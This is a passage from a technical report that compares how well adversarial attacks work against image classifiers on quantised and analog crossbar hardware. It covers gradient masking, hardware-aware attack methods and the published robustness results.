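Bernhard and colleagues also found *gradient misalignment*. For CIFAR-10 images, they computed the gradient of the loss on networks with different bit widths and measured the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients. A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average cosines were close to zero between the full-precision and quantised networks, and also between networks with different bit widths. They were lowest for the network with 1-bit weights and activations. If the cosine were exactly zero, a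 small step along the surrogate's gradient would barely change the target's loss.

Quantisation may not be the only cause of these low cosines, because the separately trained networks also had different weights. The quantised networks' gradients were approximate too, so they may not have pointed in the direction in which the loss actually rises. Rounding has no useful derivative, so the researchers used a *straight-through estimator*, which computes the gradient as if rounding left each number unchanged.

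Attacks can also transfer between networks whose gradients have low cosine similarity. FGSM images generated on the full-precision network cut the accuracy of the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks by more than half. Even slight agreement between the gradients can add up over thousands of input values.

### Analog errors that stay the same

The order of operations also affects the results of analog circuits. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) detected this effect after a few dozen repetitions, while detecting it in floating-point arithmetic takes many more. Analog circuits also have larger errors, some of which repeat on every pass.

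One of these comes from the resistance of the wires and of the circuits at their ends. Current flowing through a resistance loses voltage, so the memory devices receive less than the voltage that the formula assumes. The loss at one device depends on the currents in the rest of the grid, and therefore on the whole input and all the weights. Roy and colleagues summarise the resulting error with the *non-ideality factor*, the average over many outputs of

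(ideal output − actual output) / ideal output.

Three crossbars were simulated. The last column of the table shows what an ideal current of 7 microamperes would drop to with the average error.

| Crossbar size | Resistance of a device when on | Non-ideality factor | Remaining current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 300,000 ohms | 0.07 | 6.5 µA |
| 32 × 32 | 100,000 ohms | 0.14 | 6.0 µA |
| 64 × 64 | 100,000 ohms | 0.26 | 5.2 µA |

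Devices with higher resistance draw less current, so less voltage is lost in the wires. Tripling the device resistance in a 64 by 64 crossbar cuts the factor from 0.26 to 0.07. A larger crossbar has more devices drawing current, which raises the factor from 0.14 to 0.26 at the same device resistance.

The factor is an average, and the actual shortfall varies with the input and the weights. The network loses accuracy because the chip can't correct a varying shortfall by multiplying every output by the same number. On the crossbar with a factor of 0.26, where outputs fell short by 26% on average, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 92.44% to 88.34%.

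An attacker who knows the circuit can predict this error. Roy and colleagues did so by training a small neural network on detailed circuit simulations to estimate the current in each column.

The effect of converter precision is also predictable. An analog chip needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents back into digital numbers. Lammie and colleagues model the converters on IBM's chip as 8-bit. The converters round and clip like any other quantiser, so an attacker who knows their ranges can calculate the result. The software that loads a network onto the chip tunes the input range of each crossbar and the conductance range of each column, so the attacker needs those settings as well as the published design.

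*Programming noise* is the difference between the conductance an engineer tries to write into a device and the conductance the device ends up with. Its typical size depends on the target conductance. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, approximate the noise on phase-change memory weights, including programming noise, as random errors of 6.7%. An attacker can measure these errors only after the engineer has programmed the chip.

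### Analog errors that change

In phase-change memory, *read noise* includes slow fluctuations and random jumps in conductance. Amplifiers and other circuits at the edge of the crossbar add *output noise* to the column currents. An attacker can't predict the next value of either kind of noise.

*Drift* is a gradual change in conductance after programming. Lammie and colleagues simulated its effect on their CIFAR-10 network. Clean accuracy fell from 87.06% immediately after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. The network also became somewhat harder to attack, mostly during the first day.

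Engineers can correct much of the drift. *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing* (Antolini, Zavalloni and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that calculates with ratios between conductances. If two devices both lose 10% of their conductance, their ratio stays the same. Drift reduced that chip's performance by less than 1% after 24 hours at 85°C. Li and colleagues also correct for drift in simulations that cover up to ten years.

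Drift is partly predictable. Its average effect grows with the logarithm of time, so an attacker who knows when the chip was programmed can estimate that average. But devices drift at different rates, so the attacker has to measure the weights again from time to time.

### Does the hardware mislead the attacker or change the decision?

Roy and colleagues argue that analog hardware changes the network's decision itself. They used the Square attack to generate adversarial images on accurate digital hardware and found that analog crossbars classified many of them correctly. Misleading gradients can't explain this result because the Square attack doesn't use gradients.

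The Square attack stops as soon as its target network misclassifies the image. The finished image may therefore lie just beyond the digital network's decision boundary, where a small shift in that boundary is enough to restore the correct class. An attacker running Square on the crossbar would continue until the crossbar misclassified the image or the queries ran out. The result therefore shows that the crossbar classifies these particular images differently, not that it has fewer adversarial inputs of its own.

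Lammie and colleagues tested which errors protect a network. In a software model of their chip, they turned on only one kind of random noise at a time. The noise affected either the weights or the crossbar's outputs, and was either fixed at programming or redrawn during operation. To compare the four cases fairly, they scaled each noise until it lowered the network's clean accuracy by 5% or 10%. The table gives the standard deviations this required.

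| Noise | 5% drop, fixed | 5% drop, redrawn | 10% drop, fixed | 10% drop, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the outputs | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| On the weights | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

Fixed and redrawn noise of about the same size reduced accuracy by the same amount on average, but accuracy varied more with fixed noise because a single unlucky draw affects every image. The researchers then ran PGD against the four versions with a 5% accuracy drop. Output noise protected the network more than weight noise did, and whether the noise was fixed or redrawn made little difference. Under the Square and OnePixel attacks, redrawn output noise also protected the network more than redrawn weight noise. The complete chip, which has both kinds, fell in between.

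Another simulation mixed the two kinds of noise while holding the accuracy drop at about 5%. The attack became more successful as the share of weight noise grew.

Lammie and colleagues suggest that output noise protects better than weight noise because its size doesn't depend on the input, while the effect of weight noise does. They conclude that the location of the noise hardly matters. Their experiment can't separate input dependence from location, because only the weight noise had effects that depended on the input. Separating them would require testing output noise that grows with the input.

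An attacker who has measured a chip's fixed programming errors can include them in the gradient. Similar average scores in a simulation therefore do not show that these errors would protect equally well against such an attacker.

When Lammie and colleagues switched off all random noise in their simulated chip, the remaining predictable errors, such as converter rounding, made the network only slightly more robust than the floating-point version. Roy and colleagues reported much larger gains from crossbar errors that are also predictable. Their errors were larger, but they also generated their adversarial inputs on digital hardware, while Lammie and colleagues attacked the simulated chip directly. This fits the view that predictable errors protect a network mainly by misleading attackers who don't account for them.

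### Which images does the hardware affect?

Hardware errors affect some images more than others. In *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict which images an analog chip would get wrong without running the chip. They used *input loss curvature*, which measures how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. To estimate it, they moved each image slightly in ten random directions, recomputed the gradient each time and averaged how much it changed.

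They then ran the same images through a simulated analog chip with programming noise, read noise, drift and 9-bit converters. They counted the images that only the full-precision network classified correctly, and compared the lowest-curvature tenth of images with the highest-curvature tenth.

| Network and images | Failures, lowest curvature | Failures, highest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% |
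| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2.67% | 29.74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 97.76% | 99.3% |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are image classifiers with 18 and 50 layers. The last row gives little information about curvature because the simulated chip failed on almost every image. The researchers had not retrained the networks for analog hardware or corrected for its errors. In the other rows, failures were roughly 10 to 24 times as common on images with high curvature. Many of these images were blurred, partly hidden or taken from an unusual angle.

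Sharma and colleagues used only clean images, so their result doesn't directly measure robustness to attack. But where curvature is high, the gradient changes quickly as the image changes, which could also make a transferred attack less reliable. An attacker can calculate curvature from the full-precision network alone, so even without ever having had access to the chip or being able to predict its noise, they could still choose the images the chip is most likely to get wrong.

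## How is an attack generated on a device that computes no gradients?

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at every step. On a graphics processor, software computes it by *backpropagation*. The software runs the network forwards, stores each layer's inputs, and then works back from the loss to the image one layer at a time. Where a layer multiplied its inputs by a weight matrix, the software multiplies the gradient by the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Many networks also set negative numbers to zero between layers, and there the software passes the gradient on only where the number was positive.

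The backward pass needs the network's output, its weights and the inputs to each layer. Hardware built for inference runs only the forward pass. Roy and colleagues point out that the crossbars they studied do not support backpropagation, and the software that runs quantised networks on microcontrollers normally leaves it out too.

Adding a backward pass would not solve everything, because rounding has no useful derivative and analog chips are noisy.

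### Gradient masking on a staircase

For example, a model might take a single input x between 0 and 1 and round it to 2 bits, leaving only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Its loss equals the rounded value, and it makes a mistake once the loss reaches 2/3. The clean input is 0.40 and the perturbation budget is 0.12, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.28 to 0.52. Values in this range above 0.50 are adversarial because they round to 2/3.

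PGD cannot find adversarial inputs when it starts from 0.40. The loss is shaped like a staircase, and 0.40 lies on a flat step where the gradient is zero. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero there, so it stays where it is. A random start helps only if it lands above 0.50, which has about an 8% chance of happening.

This is an example of gradient masking, for which Athalye and colleagues describe several causes. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because a step has no derivative. *Stochastic gradients* vary randomly between runs. In very deep computations, gradients can also become too small or too large to use. Rounding on a quantised device shatters gradients, and read noise on an analog chip makes them stochastic.

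A tester can look for masking by raising the budget. Every classifier should fail if the attacker may change the image without limit, so an attack that never reaches 100% success is missing images that would fool the model. In the staircase model, PGD stays at 0.40 whether the budget is 0.12 or 0.60. Athalye and colleagues also recommend trying 100,000 or more random inputs within the budget. If one of them fools the model where a gradient attack did not, the gradients are probably misleading.

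### Replacing the derivative but keeping the device

The simplest way to handle rounding is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding only in the backward pass. This makes the estimated slope 1 everywhere in the staircase model, so PGD moves up from 0.40, passes 0.50 and succeeds.

Athalye and colleagues generalised this into *backward pass differentiable approximation*. The attacker replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a similar smooth function, but only in the backward pass. They tested this on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel into a row of bits. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers had attacked it with a method made for such bits, which left a CIFAR-10 network 50% accurate at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell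 to 1% at about half that budget.

The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely, because the attacker was then optimising against a different network. An attacker can run the forward pass on a digital device or on a copy that reproduces its arithmetic exactly, including the rounding, but an analog chip has to run its own forward pass.

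Substitute gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so these attacks usually need more steps than an attack with true gradients.

### The attack on IBM's chip

Lammie and colleagues used the physical phase-change chip for the forward pass and a software copy of the network for the backward pass. Their preprint describes the procedure for PGD as follows.

1. They programmed the trained weights into the chip and tuned its input and conductance ranges.
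2. They ran the current version of the image through the chip, and recorded the inputs to every layer and the final class scores.
3. They estimated the weights that the chip was actually using.
4. They built a copy of the network in PyTorch and passed random inputs through it, so that PyTorch registered the sequence of operations. They then overwrote the copy's layer inputs, weights and scores with the values from the chip.
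5. PyTorch computed the gradient on this copy in floating-point arithmetic, with straight-through estimators wherever a step had no usable derivative.
6. PGD changed the image, and the new version went back to the chip.

The recorded layer inputs matter because analog errors can change which parts of the network are active. If a value is 0.02 in software but −0.01 on the chip, backpropagation with the software value lets the gradient through at that point, while backpropagation with the recorded value correctly blocks it.

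The weights need measuring because of programming noise. Lammie and colleagues fed 2,000 random vectors through each crossbar and looked for the matrix that best explained the outputs:

Ĝ = the matrix G that minimises Σ_b ‖G x_b − ỹ_b‖.

Here x_b is the b-th input vector, ỹ_b is the output vector that the crossbar returned, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A perfect crossbar with weights G would output G x_b, so the formula gives the weights whose predictions are closest to the measurements overall. The preprint's formula adds up the lengths of the errors instead of their squares, so large errors have less influence than in the usual least-squares method.

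For example, a column has two weights, which the engineer intended to be 0.50 and −0.30. The attacker makes three measurements.

| Input vector | Intended output | Measured output | Output with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| (0, 1) | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

No pair of weights fits all three measurements exactly, because each contains some read noise. Ordinary least squares gives 0.53 and −0.30, which misses every measurement by only 0.01. The attacker has learned that the first weight is about 0.03 too high.

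A column of the IBM chip has 256 weights, so 2,000 measurements provide almost eight equations for each unknown. Much of the read noise averages out, while the estimate keeps the fixed programming error, which the attacker wants to capture. But a single matrix can describe only errors that scale with the input, so it misses effects such as converter rounding and any voltage loss that depends on the whole input.

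The estimate also goes out of date, because the conductances drift during such a slow attack. If every conductance in a layer fell by the same fraction, the gradient through that layer would keep its direction and PGD would work almost as well, but devices drift at different rates, which changes the direction. Lammie and colleagues therefore propose measuring the weights again during a long attack. Reprogramming every device after each adversarial image would be impractical, and it would introduce new programming errors in place of the ones the attacker had just measured.

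Lammie and colleagues considered training a neural network to imitate the chip, but decided against it because it would need a lot of data from each chip. They also attacked the chip with OnePixel, which needs no backward pass.

### A simpler version for simulated crossbars

Roy and colleagues also ran the forward pass on the analog hardware, in their case a simulated crossbar, and recorded the numbers in every layer. For the backward pass, they assumed that each crossbar multiplied perfectly. They used the trained weights, which their attacker already knew, instead of estimating them. Using the trained weights is reasonable in their simulation, where the errors come mainly from resistance in the wires and circuits. On a physical chip, it would leave the programming errors out of the gradient.

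Suppose a column should deliver 7 microamperes but delivers 5.2 because of voltage lost in the wires. The attack of Roy and colleagues uses the lower value to compute the loss and the next layer's input. But it calculates the effect of changing an input voltage as if the wires lost no voltage, so the resulting gradient is inaccurate.

Roy and colleagues simulated the crossbars with a small neural network, which is differentiable. Their attacker could have tried to strengthen the attack by sending the gradient back through that network, using straight-through estimators for the steps that split numbers into bits.

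Like any real attack, both schemes give only a lower bound on what an ideal attacker could achieve. An attack may fail on an image because the idealised backward pass pointed it in the wrong direction, or because the search stopped too early. Neither scheme measures how much stronger an ideal attack would be.

### Averaging over noisy reads

Expectation over transformation, the standard attack on noisy systems, relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. At each step the attacker runs the same image k times, computes a gradient from each run and takes the mean:

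gradient of the average loss ≈ (1/k) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k).

Averaging k independent reads reduces the random error by a factor of √k, so ten reads cut it to about a third.

Athalye and colleagues attacked *stochastic activation pruning*, a defence that randomly sets some of the numbers in each layer to zero. As in an analog chip, the randomness arises inside the network. The defence's original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten runs at each one, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

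Lammie and colleagues do not describe averaging over several passes when they generate adversarial inputs. They repeated each test ten times, but on finished adversarial images. Their weight estimate averages many reads, but the layer inputs and class scores used in each gradient come from a noisy pass. Averaging these over several passes might have made the attack stronger.

Averaging also helps gradient-free attacks such as OnePixel and Square choose the better of two candidates. Suppose a change would raise the average loss from 1.00 to 1.02, and each read has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one read of each candidate, the attacker picks the wrong one 39% of the time. With 25 reads of each, this falls to 8%, but the attack takes 25 times as long.

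### Estimating the gradient from outputs

An attacker who can see only the scores can still estimate a gradient by changing the input and watching the loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, do this one input value at a time. They raise value i by a small amount h, lower it by h, and divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two points:

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h in value i) − L(x − h in value i) ) / 2h.

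This takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 for a full gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. Inception-v3, a larger image classifier, has 268,203 input values, so one gradient would take 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds per query, a single PGD step would take about an hour and a half. ZOO therefore updates only a small batch of pixels at a time, starting with those likely to matter most, and searches for a coarser perturbation on large images.

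Uesato and colleagues used an older method called *simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA), which changes all the values at once. It draws a random direction v, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and computes

g ≈ v · ( L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ) / 2δ,

where δ is the size of the change. It then averages over several directions. The table applies this to a loss whose true gradient is (3, −1, 2).

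| Direction v | Slope along v | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4, 4) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2, −2) |
| Average | | (3, −1, 2) |

Each gradient estimate is poor, but averaging the estimates cancels much of the error. The average is still approximate because an input with thousands of values has too many directions to try them all. PGD uses only the signs of the estimated gradient, so a rough estimate is good enough for many steps.

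Query-based estimates can still fail on a quantised device. Here are the slopes that different methods would find in the staircase model at the clean input and just below the jump at 0.50.

| Method | Slope at 0.40 | Slope at 0.495 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Queries with h = 0.01 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Queries with h = 0.11 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight-through estimator | 1 | 1 |

A small h either misses the jump or greatly exaggerates it. A larger h spans the jump and gives a useful slope at both points. Bernhard and colleagues saw this problem when they attacked quantised CIFAR-10 networks in software. The table gives the networks' remaining accuracy with both weights and activations rounded. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without a random start, and here it used straight-through gradients.

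| Bits | Clean | BIM | ZOO | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 6% | 73% | 0% |
| 2 | 87% | 6% | 83% | 0% |
| 1 | 79% | 66% | 56% | 16% |

SPSA fooled the network rounded to 2 bits on every image, although testing with ZOO alone would have made that network seem highly robust. BIM and SPSA both had a budget of 0.03, while ZOO has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, ZOO again reduced accuracy to 0%, so rounding the activations caused the masking.

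SPSA probably works better because it changes every pixel at once. If a unit adds up 3,072 inputs with weights of similar size, a random change to all of them typically moves the sum about 55 times as far as the same change to one input. Changing them all is therefore much more likely to push an activation into another bucket. The larger signal also helps on a noisy chip, where dividing by a small number magnifies the noise. With h at 0.01, noise of 0.01 in each loss causes an error of about 0.7 in ZOO's slope.

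The straight-through estimator works poorly on the 1-bit network. BIM, which uses the estimator, left the network 66% accurate, while SPSA left it 16% accurate at the same budget. The estimator treats rounding as the identity, which is a poor approximation when rounding turns 0.1 into 1.

### Training a surrogate on the device's outputs

The attacker can also query the device in advance and train a surrogate to imitate its outputs. Roy and colleagues ran training images through a network on the simulated crossbar, recorded the scores, and trained three networks of different depths to reproduce them. They then ran PGD on the three networks together. Software can compute gradients for all three, so the attack needs no backward pass through the hardware.

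Roy and colleagues class this as a hardware-in-the-loop attack because the crossbar supplied the surrogate's training data. In this report's terminology, it is a transfer attack because the attacker generates the adversarial inputs on the surrogate. Its success depends on how well the surrogate learned both the task and the hardware's errors.

### Access and queries

The methods differ in what the attacker has to observe and how often the device has to run.

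| Method | What the attacker needs | Runs of the device |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through gradients on an exact software copy | Weights, number format and scales | None |
| Device forward, software backward | Scores, inputs to every layer, known or estimated weights | 1 per step, plus any weight measurements |
| The same, averaged over ten reads | The same | 10 per step |
| ZOO | Probability of each class | 2 per input value changed |
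| SPSA | Scores | 2 per random direction |
| Surrogate trained on outputs | Scores | 1 per training image, then none |

For SPSA, Bernhard and colleagues used 128 directions in each of 100 steps, with two runs per direction, or 25,600 runs per image. A test with 1,000 images would need 25.6 million runs, which would take about 30 days on a microcontroller at a tenth of a second per run. For the same images, PGD with 30 steps and a software backward pass would need 30,000 runs, or 50 minutes.

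An analog chip would drift over a month of queries. Lammie and colleagues note that an attacker who sees only the scores can't correct for drift effectively without knowing exactly when the chip was programmed.

Allowing fewer queries would save time, but Athalye and colleagues argue against limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. They write that a system on which an adversarial image takes ten seconds to generate is no more robust than a system on which it takes one second.

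## How much simulated analog robustness survives a hardware-aware attack?

Roy and colleagues tested networks on simulated analog crossbars against two kinds of attacker. One assumed the network ran on accurate digital hardware, and the other generated adversarial inputs using a simulated crossbar. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the weights and simulated the same crossbar as the target removed about three quarters of the robustness the hardware had seemed to provide.

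The study used the three crossbars described earlier, with non-ideality factors (average errors) of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.26. Roy and colleagues trained ResNets with 20 layers for CIFAR-10, 32 for CIFAR-100 and 18 for ImageNet. They tested only 1,000 ImageNet images. To run a network on the simulated hardware, their software cut each layer's weights into crossbar-sized tiles. It also split every weight and input into groups of a few bits, because one memory device can hold only a few distinct levels.

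The crossbars' errors lowered accuracy even without an attack.

| Clean accuracy | Digital | Crossbar 0.07 | Crossbar 0.14 | Crossbar 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44% | 90.35% | 90.42% | 88.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.42% | 63.89% | 62.44% | 55.48% |
| ImageNet | 69.56% | 65.20% | 64.90% | 62.50% |

### Attackers who know the weights

In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the trained weights and ran PGD for 30 steps. The unaware attacker computed the adversarial images entirely on digital hardware and then transferred them to the crossbar. The aware attacker ran each forward pass on the crossbar and used the idealised backward pass described in the previous section. The table gives adversarial accuracy, and the target in the last two columns is the crossbar with factor 0.26.

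| Images and budget | Digital network | Crossbar, inputs made on digital hardware | Crossbar, inputs made on the same crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |

On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the crossbar's advantage over the digital network shrinks from 35.34 points to 9.20, a 74% reduction. The reduction is 92% at 2/255, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 96% on ImageNet, where the remaining advantage is 0.40 points, or four images out of 1,000.

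Attack success rates lead to a similar conclusion. If we ignore images that an attack happens to correct, the CIFAR-10 attack at 1/255 succeeds on 79% of images on the digital network. On the crossbar, it succeeds on 38% with transferred inputs and 67% with inputs generated on the crossbar.

Roy and colleagues conclude that the crossbar's errors help even against an attacker with full knowledge of the hardware. But the attacker on the digital network had exact gradients, while the attacker on the crossbar had to compute gradients as if its matrix products were perfect. Some of the remaining 9.20 points may therefore reflect a weaker attack. An attacker who had better gradients and also kept the old images that worked could lower the crossbar's 28.84% but not raise it.

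Roy and colleagues also tested existing software defences against unaware attackers. Rounding the input image to 4 bits, with no special hardware, scored 55.29% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, almost exactly the same as the crossbar. Stochastic activation pruning scored 64.26%. On ImageNet, random resizing and padding scored 44.30%, more than four times the crossbar's 10.30%. The stronger attacks described earlier defeated both randomised defences almost completely, although with larger budgets, so a high score against an unaware attacker is weak evidence of protection.

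The size of the ImageNet gain also depends on how correct answers are counted. *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the same study, reported a gain of 31.70 points instead of 9.90. The larger figure counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Both gains were measured against attackers who did not know about the crossbar.

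### Attackers who see only the outputs

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can mount a transfer attack by running PGD on the three surrogates described in the previous section. Roy and colleagues call this an ensemble attack. The hardware-unaware attacker trains the surrogates on output scores from the digital network, and the hardware-aware attacker trains them on scores from a crossbar.

With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the hardware-unaware attack left the digital network 18.91% accurate and the crossbar with factor 0.26 30.35% accurate, a difference of 11.44 points. When the surrogates were trained on that crossbar's scores, its accuracy fell to 1.27%, which is 17.64 points below the digital network's accuracy under the unaware attack.

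Matching the hardware is unlikely to be the whole reason. The table gives the results for the other targets. In every case, the hardware-aware attacker collected scores from the 0.26 crossbar.

| Target | CIFAR-10, digital scores | CIFAR-10, crossbar scores | CIFAR-100, digital scores | CIFAR-100, crossbar scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar 0.07 | 17.15% | 1.95% | 8.03% | 8.54% |
| Crossbar 0.14 | 26.60% | 1.45% | 11.95% | 2.74% |
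| Crossbar 0.26 | 30.35% | 1.27% | 12.59% | 2.17% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack built from the 0.26 crossbar's scores reduced the 0.07 crossbar's accuracy to 1.95%. This is surprising because the 0.07 crossbar behaves almost like digital hardware, so digital scores should have produced a stronger attack on it. The surrogates trained on crossbar scores may have been better for reasons unrelated to the hardware. Attacking the digital network with them would test this. If its accuracy also fell to about 2%, the crossbar would be no weaker than the digital network.

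The CIFAR-100 results fit the hardware explanation better. There, using the crossbar scores made the attack much stronger against the two less ideal targets and slightly weaker against the nearly ideal one.

### Tuning an attack to the wrong crossbar

An attacker may know that a device is analog but have a different crossbar from the one in the device. Roy and colleagues tested this case by generating white-box adversarial inputs on the 0.26 crossbar and evaluating them on all three crossbars. The next table compares those inputs with inputs generated on digital hardware, at a budget of 1/255.

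| Target | CIFAR-10, made on digital hardware | CIFAR-10, made on crossbar 0.26 | CIFAR-100, made on digital hardware | CIFAR-100, made on crossbar 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar 0.07 | 17.56% | 43.45% | 6.53% | 28.21% |
| Crossbar 0.14 | 46.12% | 31.78% | 24.22% | 10.86% |
| Crossbar 0.26 | 54.98% | 28.84% | 28.47% | 9.73% |

On CIFAR-10, using the wrong crossbar hurt the attacker on the 0.07 target, as noted earlier, but helped on the 0.14 target, where accuracy fell from 46.12% to 31.78%. (For the 0.07 target, the text of the paper gives 0.60% instead of 17.56%. That number matches the ImageNet entry in the paper's own table of results, and 17.56% is the table's figure for CIFAR-10.)

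The non-ideality factors roughly explain these results, since the stronger attack in both cases came from the source whose factor was closer to the target's. If accurate digital hardware has a factor of 0, it is 0.07 away from the first target, while the attacker's crossbar is 0.19 away. For the second target, the distances are 0.14 and 0.12, so the crossbar is slightly closer. Roy and colleagues saw the same pattern in their ensemble attacks on the 0.26 crossbar, which worked better when the attacker had queried the 0.14 crossbar than the 0.07 one.

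The factor can't predict how much stronger an attack will be, though. On the 0.14 target, the two distances differ by only 0.02, but the accuracies differ by more than 14 points. The factor averages over all outputs, and two crossbars with similar averages can have their largest errors in different places.

An attacker who is unsure which hardware the target uses can try both sets of inputs. Keeping the more damaging set for each target would leave CIFAR-10 accuracy at 17.56%, 31.78% and 28.84% on the three crossbars, and choosing image by image could lower these further. The nearly ideal crossbar then has no advantage over the digital network's 19.64%. The 0.14 crossbar has the highest accuracy, but it is one of the two targets for which Roy and colleagues give no white-box result with matching inputs.

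These crossbars differ by design, in size or in the resistance of their devices. Manufacturing variation also makes chips of the same design differ. Paudel and Tragoudas (2023) studied this variation for networks on memristor crossbars, which store weights in devices with programmable resistance, and found that attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts on different chips. Roy and colleagues expect such differences to make attacks transfer less well from one analog chip to another. An attacker who owns one chip may therefore overestimate the damage the same images would do to someone else's chip.

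### The Square attack with two different settings

Roy and colleagues also ran hardware-unaware and hardware-aware versions of the gradient-free Square attack, but with different settings. The unaware version allowed perturbations of up to 4/255 and 1,000 queries per image, or 500 on ImageNet. The aware version, which queried the crossbar, allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 but only 30 queries.

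| CIFAR-10 | 4/255, 1,000 queries to digital hardware | 8/255, 30 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Digital network | 9.29% | 67.50% |
| Crossbar 0.14 | 73.79% | 66.60% |

In the second column, the attacker queried the digital network to attack the digital network and the 0.14 crossbar to attack the crossbar.

The drop of only seven points in the bottom row doesn't show that most of the crossbar's robustness survived when the attacker had access to it, because the 30-query attack was much weaker on the digital network too. It is safer to compare the two rows within each column. The crossbar leads by 64.50 points when the attacker queries digital hardware and trails by 0.90 when the attacker queries the crossbar itself. On a test of 1,000 images, a difference of 0.90 points could easily be chance.

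Under the 30-query attack on CIFAR-100, the crossbar's accuracy was 32.50%, compared with 40.10% for the digital network. The gap was already there before the attack, because the crossbar's errors had lowered its clean accuracy by about nine points. The attack lowered accuracy by similar amounts on both platforms, about 30 points on the crossbar and 31 on the digital network.

Against this weak attack, then, the crossbar has no clear advantage. A direct attack with 1,000 queries might still reveal one.

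### Networks already trained to resist attacks

The networks discussed so far had no other defence. Engineers who expect attacks usually add *adversarial training*, which repeatedly generates adversarial images against the current network and trains it to classify them correctly. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, ran such networks on the simulated crossbars with factors 0.14 and 0.26. They trained each network with a budget of 2, 4, 6 or 8 out of 255, then attacked it with a range of budgets.

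Every attacker in this study assumed digital hardware, so the reported gains were measured only on inputs generated in software and evaluated on a simulated crossbar.

Adversarial training made the networks more sensitive to the crossbar's errors. On the 0.14 crossbar, their clean accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 3.4 for ordinary networks. On the 0.26 crossbar, it fell by an average of 10.3 points, compared with 6.4. The largest drop was 20.12 points. Tao and colleagues traced this sensitivity to the later layers, where the same hardware errors distorted the outputs of adversarially trained networks more than those of ordinary networks. They suggest that adversarial training produces weights where small changes raise the loss sharply.

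Under PGD, the crossbars usually helped only when the attack's budget exceeded the training budget, typically by 5 to 10 points. Tao and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. The hardware's errors make the network misclassify some images, but they also stop some transferred attacks from working. The errors mostly do harm when the perturbation is small, because the trained network needs little extra protection, but the failed transfers outweigh that harm as the perturbation grows. One exception is a CIFAR-100 network trained at 6/255 and attacked at 8/255, which did slightly worse on both crossbars than on digital hardware.

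The gains were larger with the Square attack, reaching 20 to 30 points at a budget of 16/255. The earlier Square results suggest that transferred inputs from this attack can also exaggerate a crossbar's robustness the most.

These CIFAR-10 results show what the gains cost.

| Training budget | Hardware | Clean | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Digital | 84.55% | 69.42% | 16.20% |
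| 2/255 | Crossbar 0.26 | 75.98% | 66.26% | 27.79% |
| 6/255 | Digital | 75.22% | 67.25% | 37.69% |
| 6/255 | Crossbar 0.26 | 69.27% | 62.88% | 42.20% |

Moving the first network to the crossbar raises its accuracy at 8/255 by 11.59 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 8.57 points. Staying on digital hardware and training at 6/255 would lower clean accuracy by about the same amount. The network trained at 6/255 is 37.69% accurate at 8/255, almost ten points more than the first network on the crossbar, even though the attack on it is generated on its own platform.

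Under the Square attack at 8/255, the order reverses, and the first network scores 63.75% on the crossbar while the digital network trained at 6/255 scores 58.77%. Again, only the digital network was tested on inputs generated to attack it.

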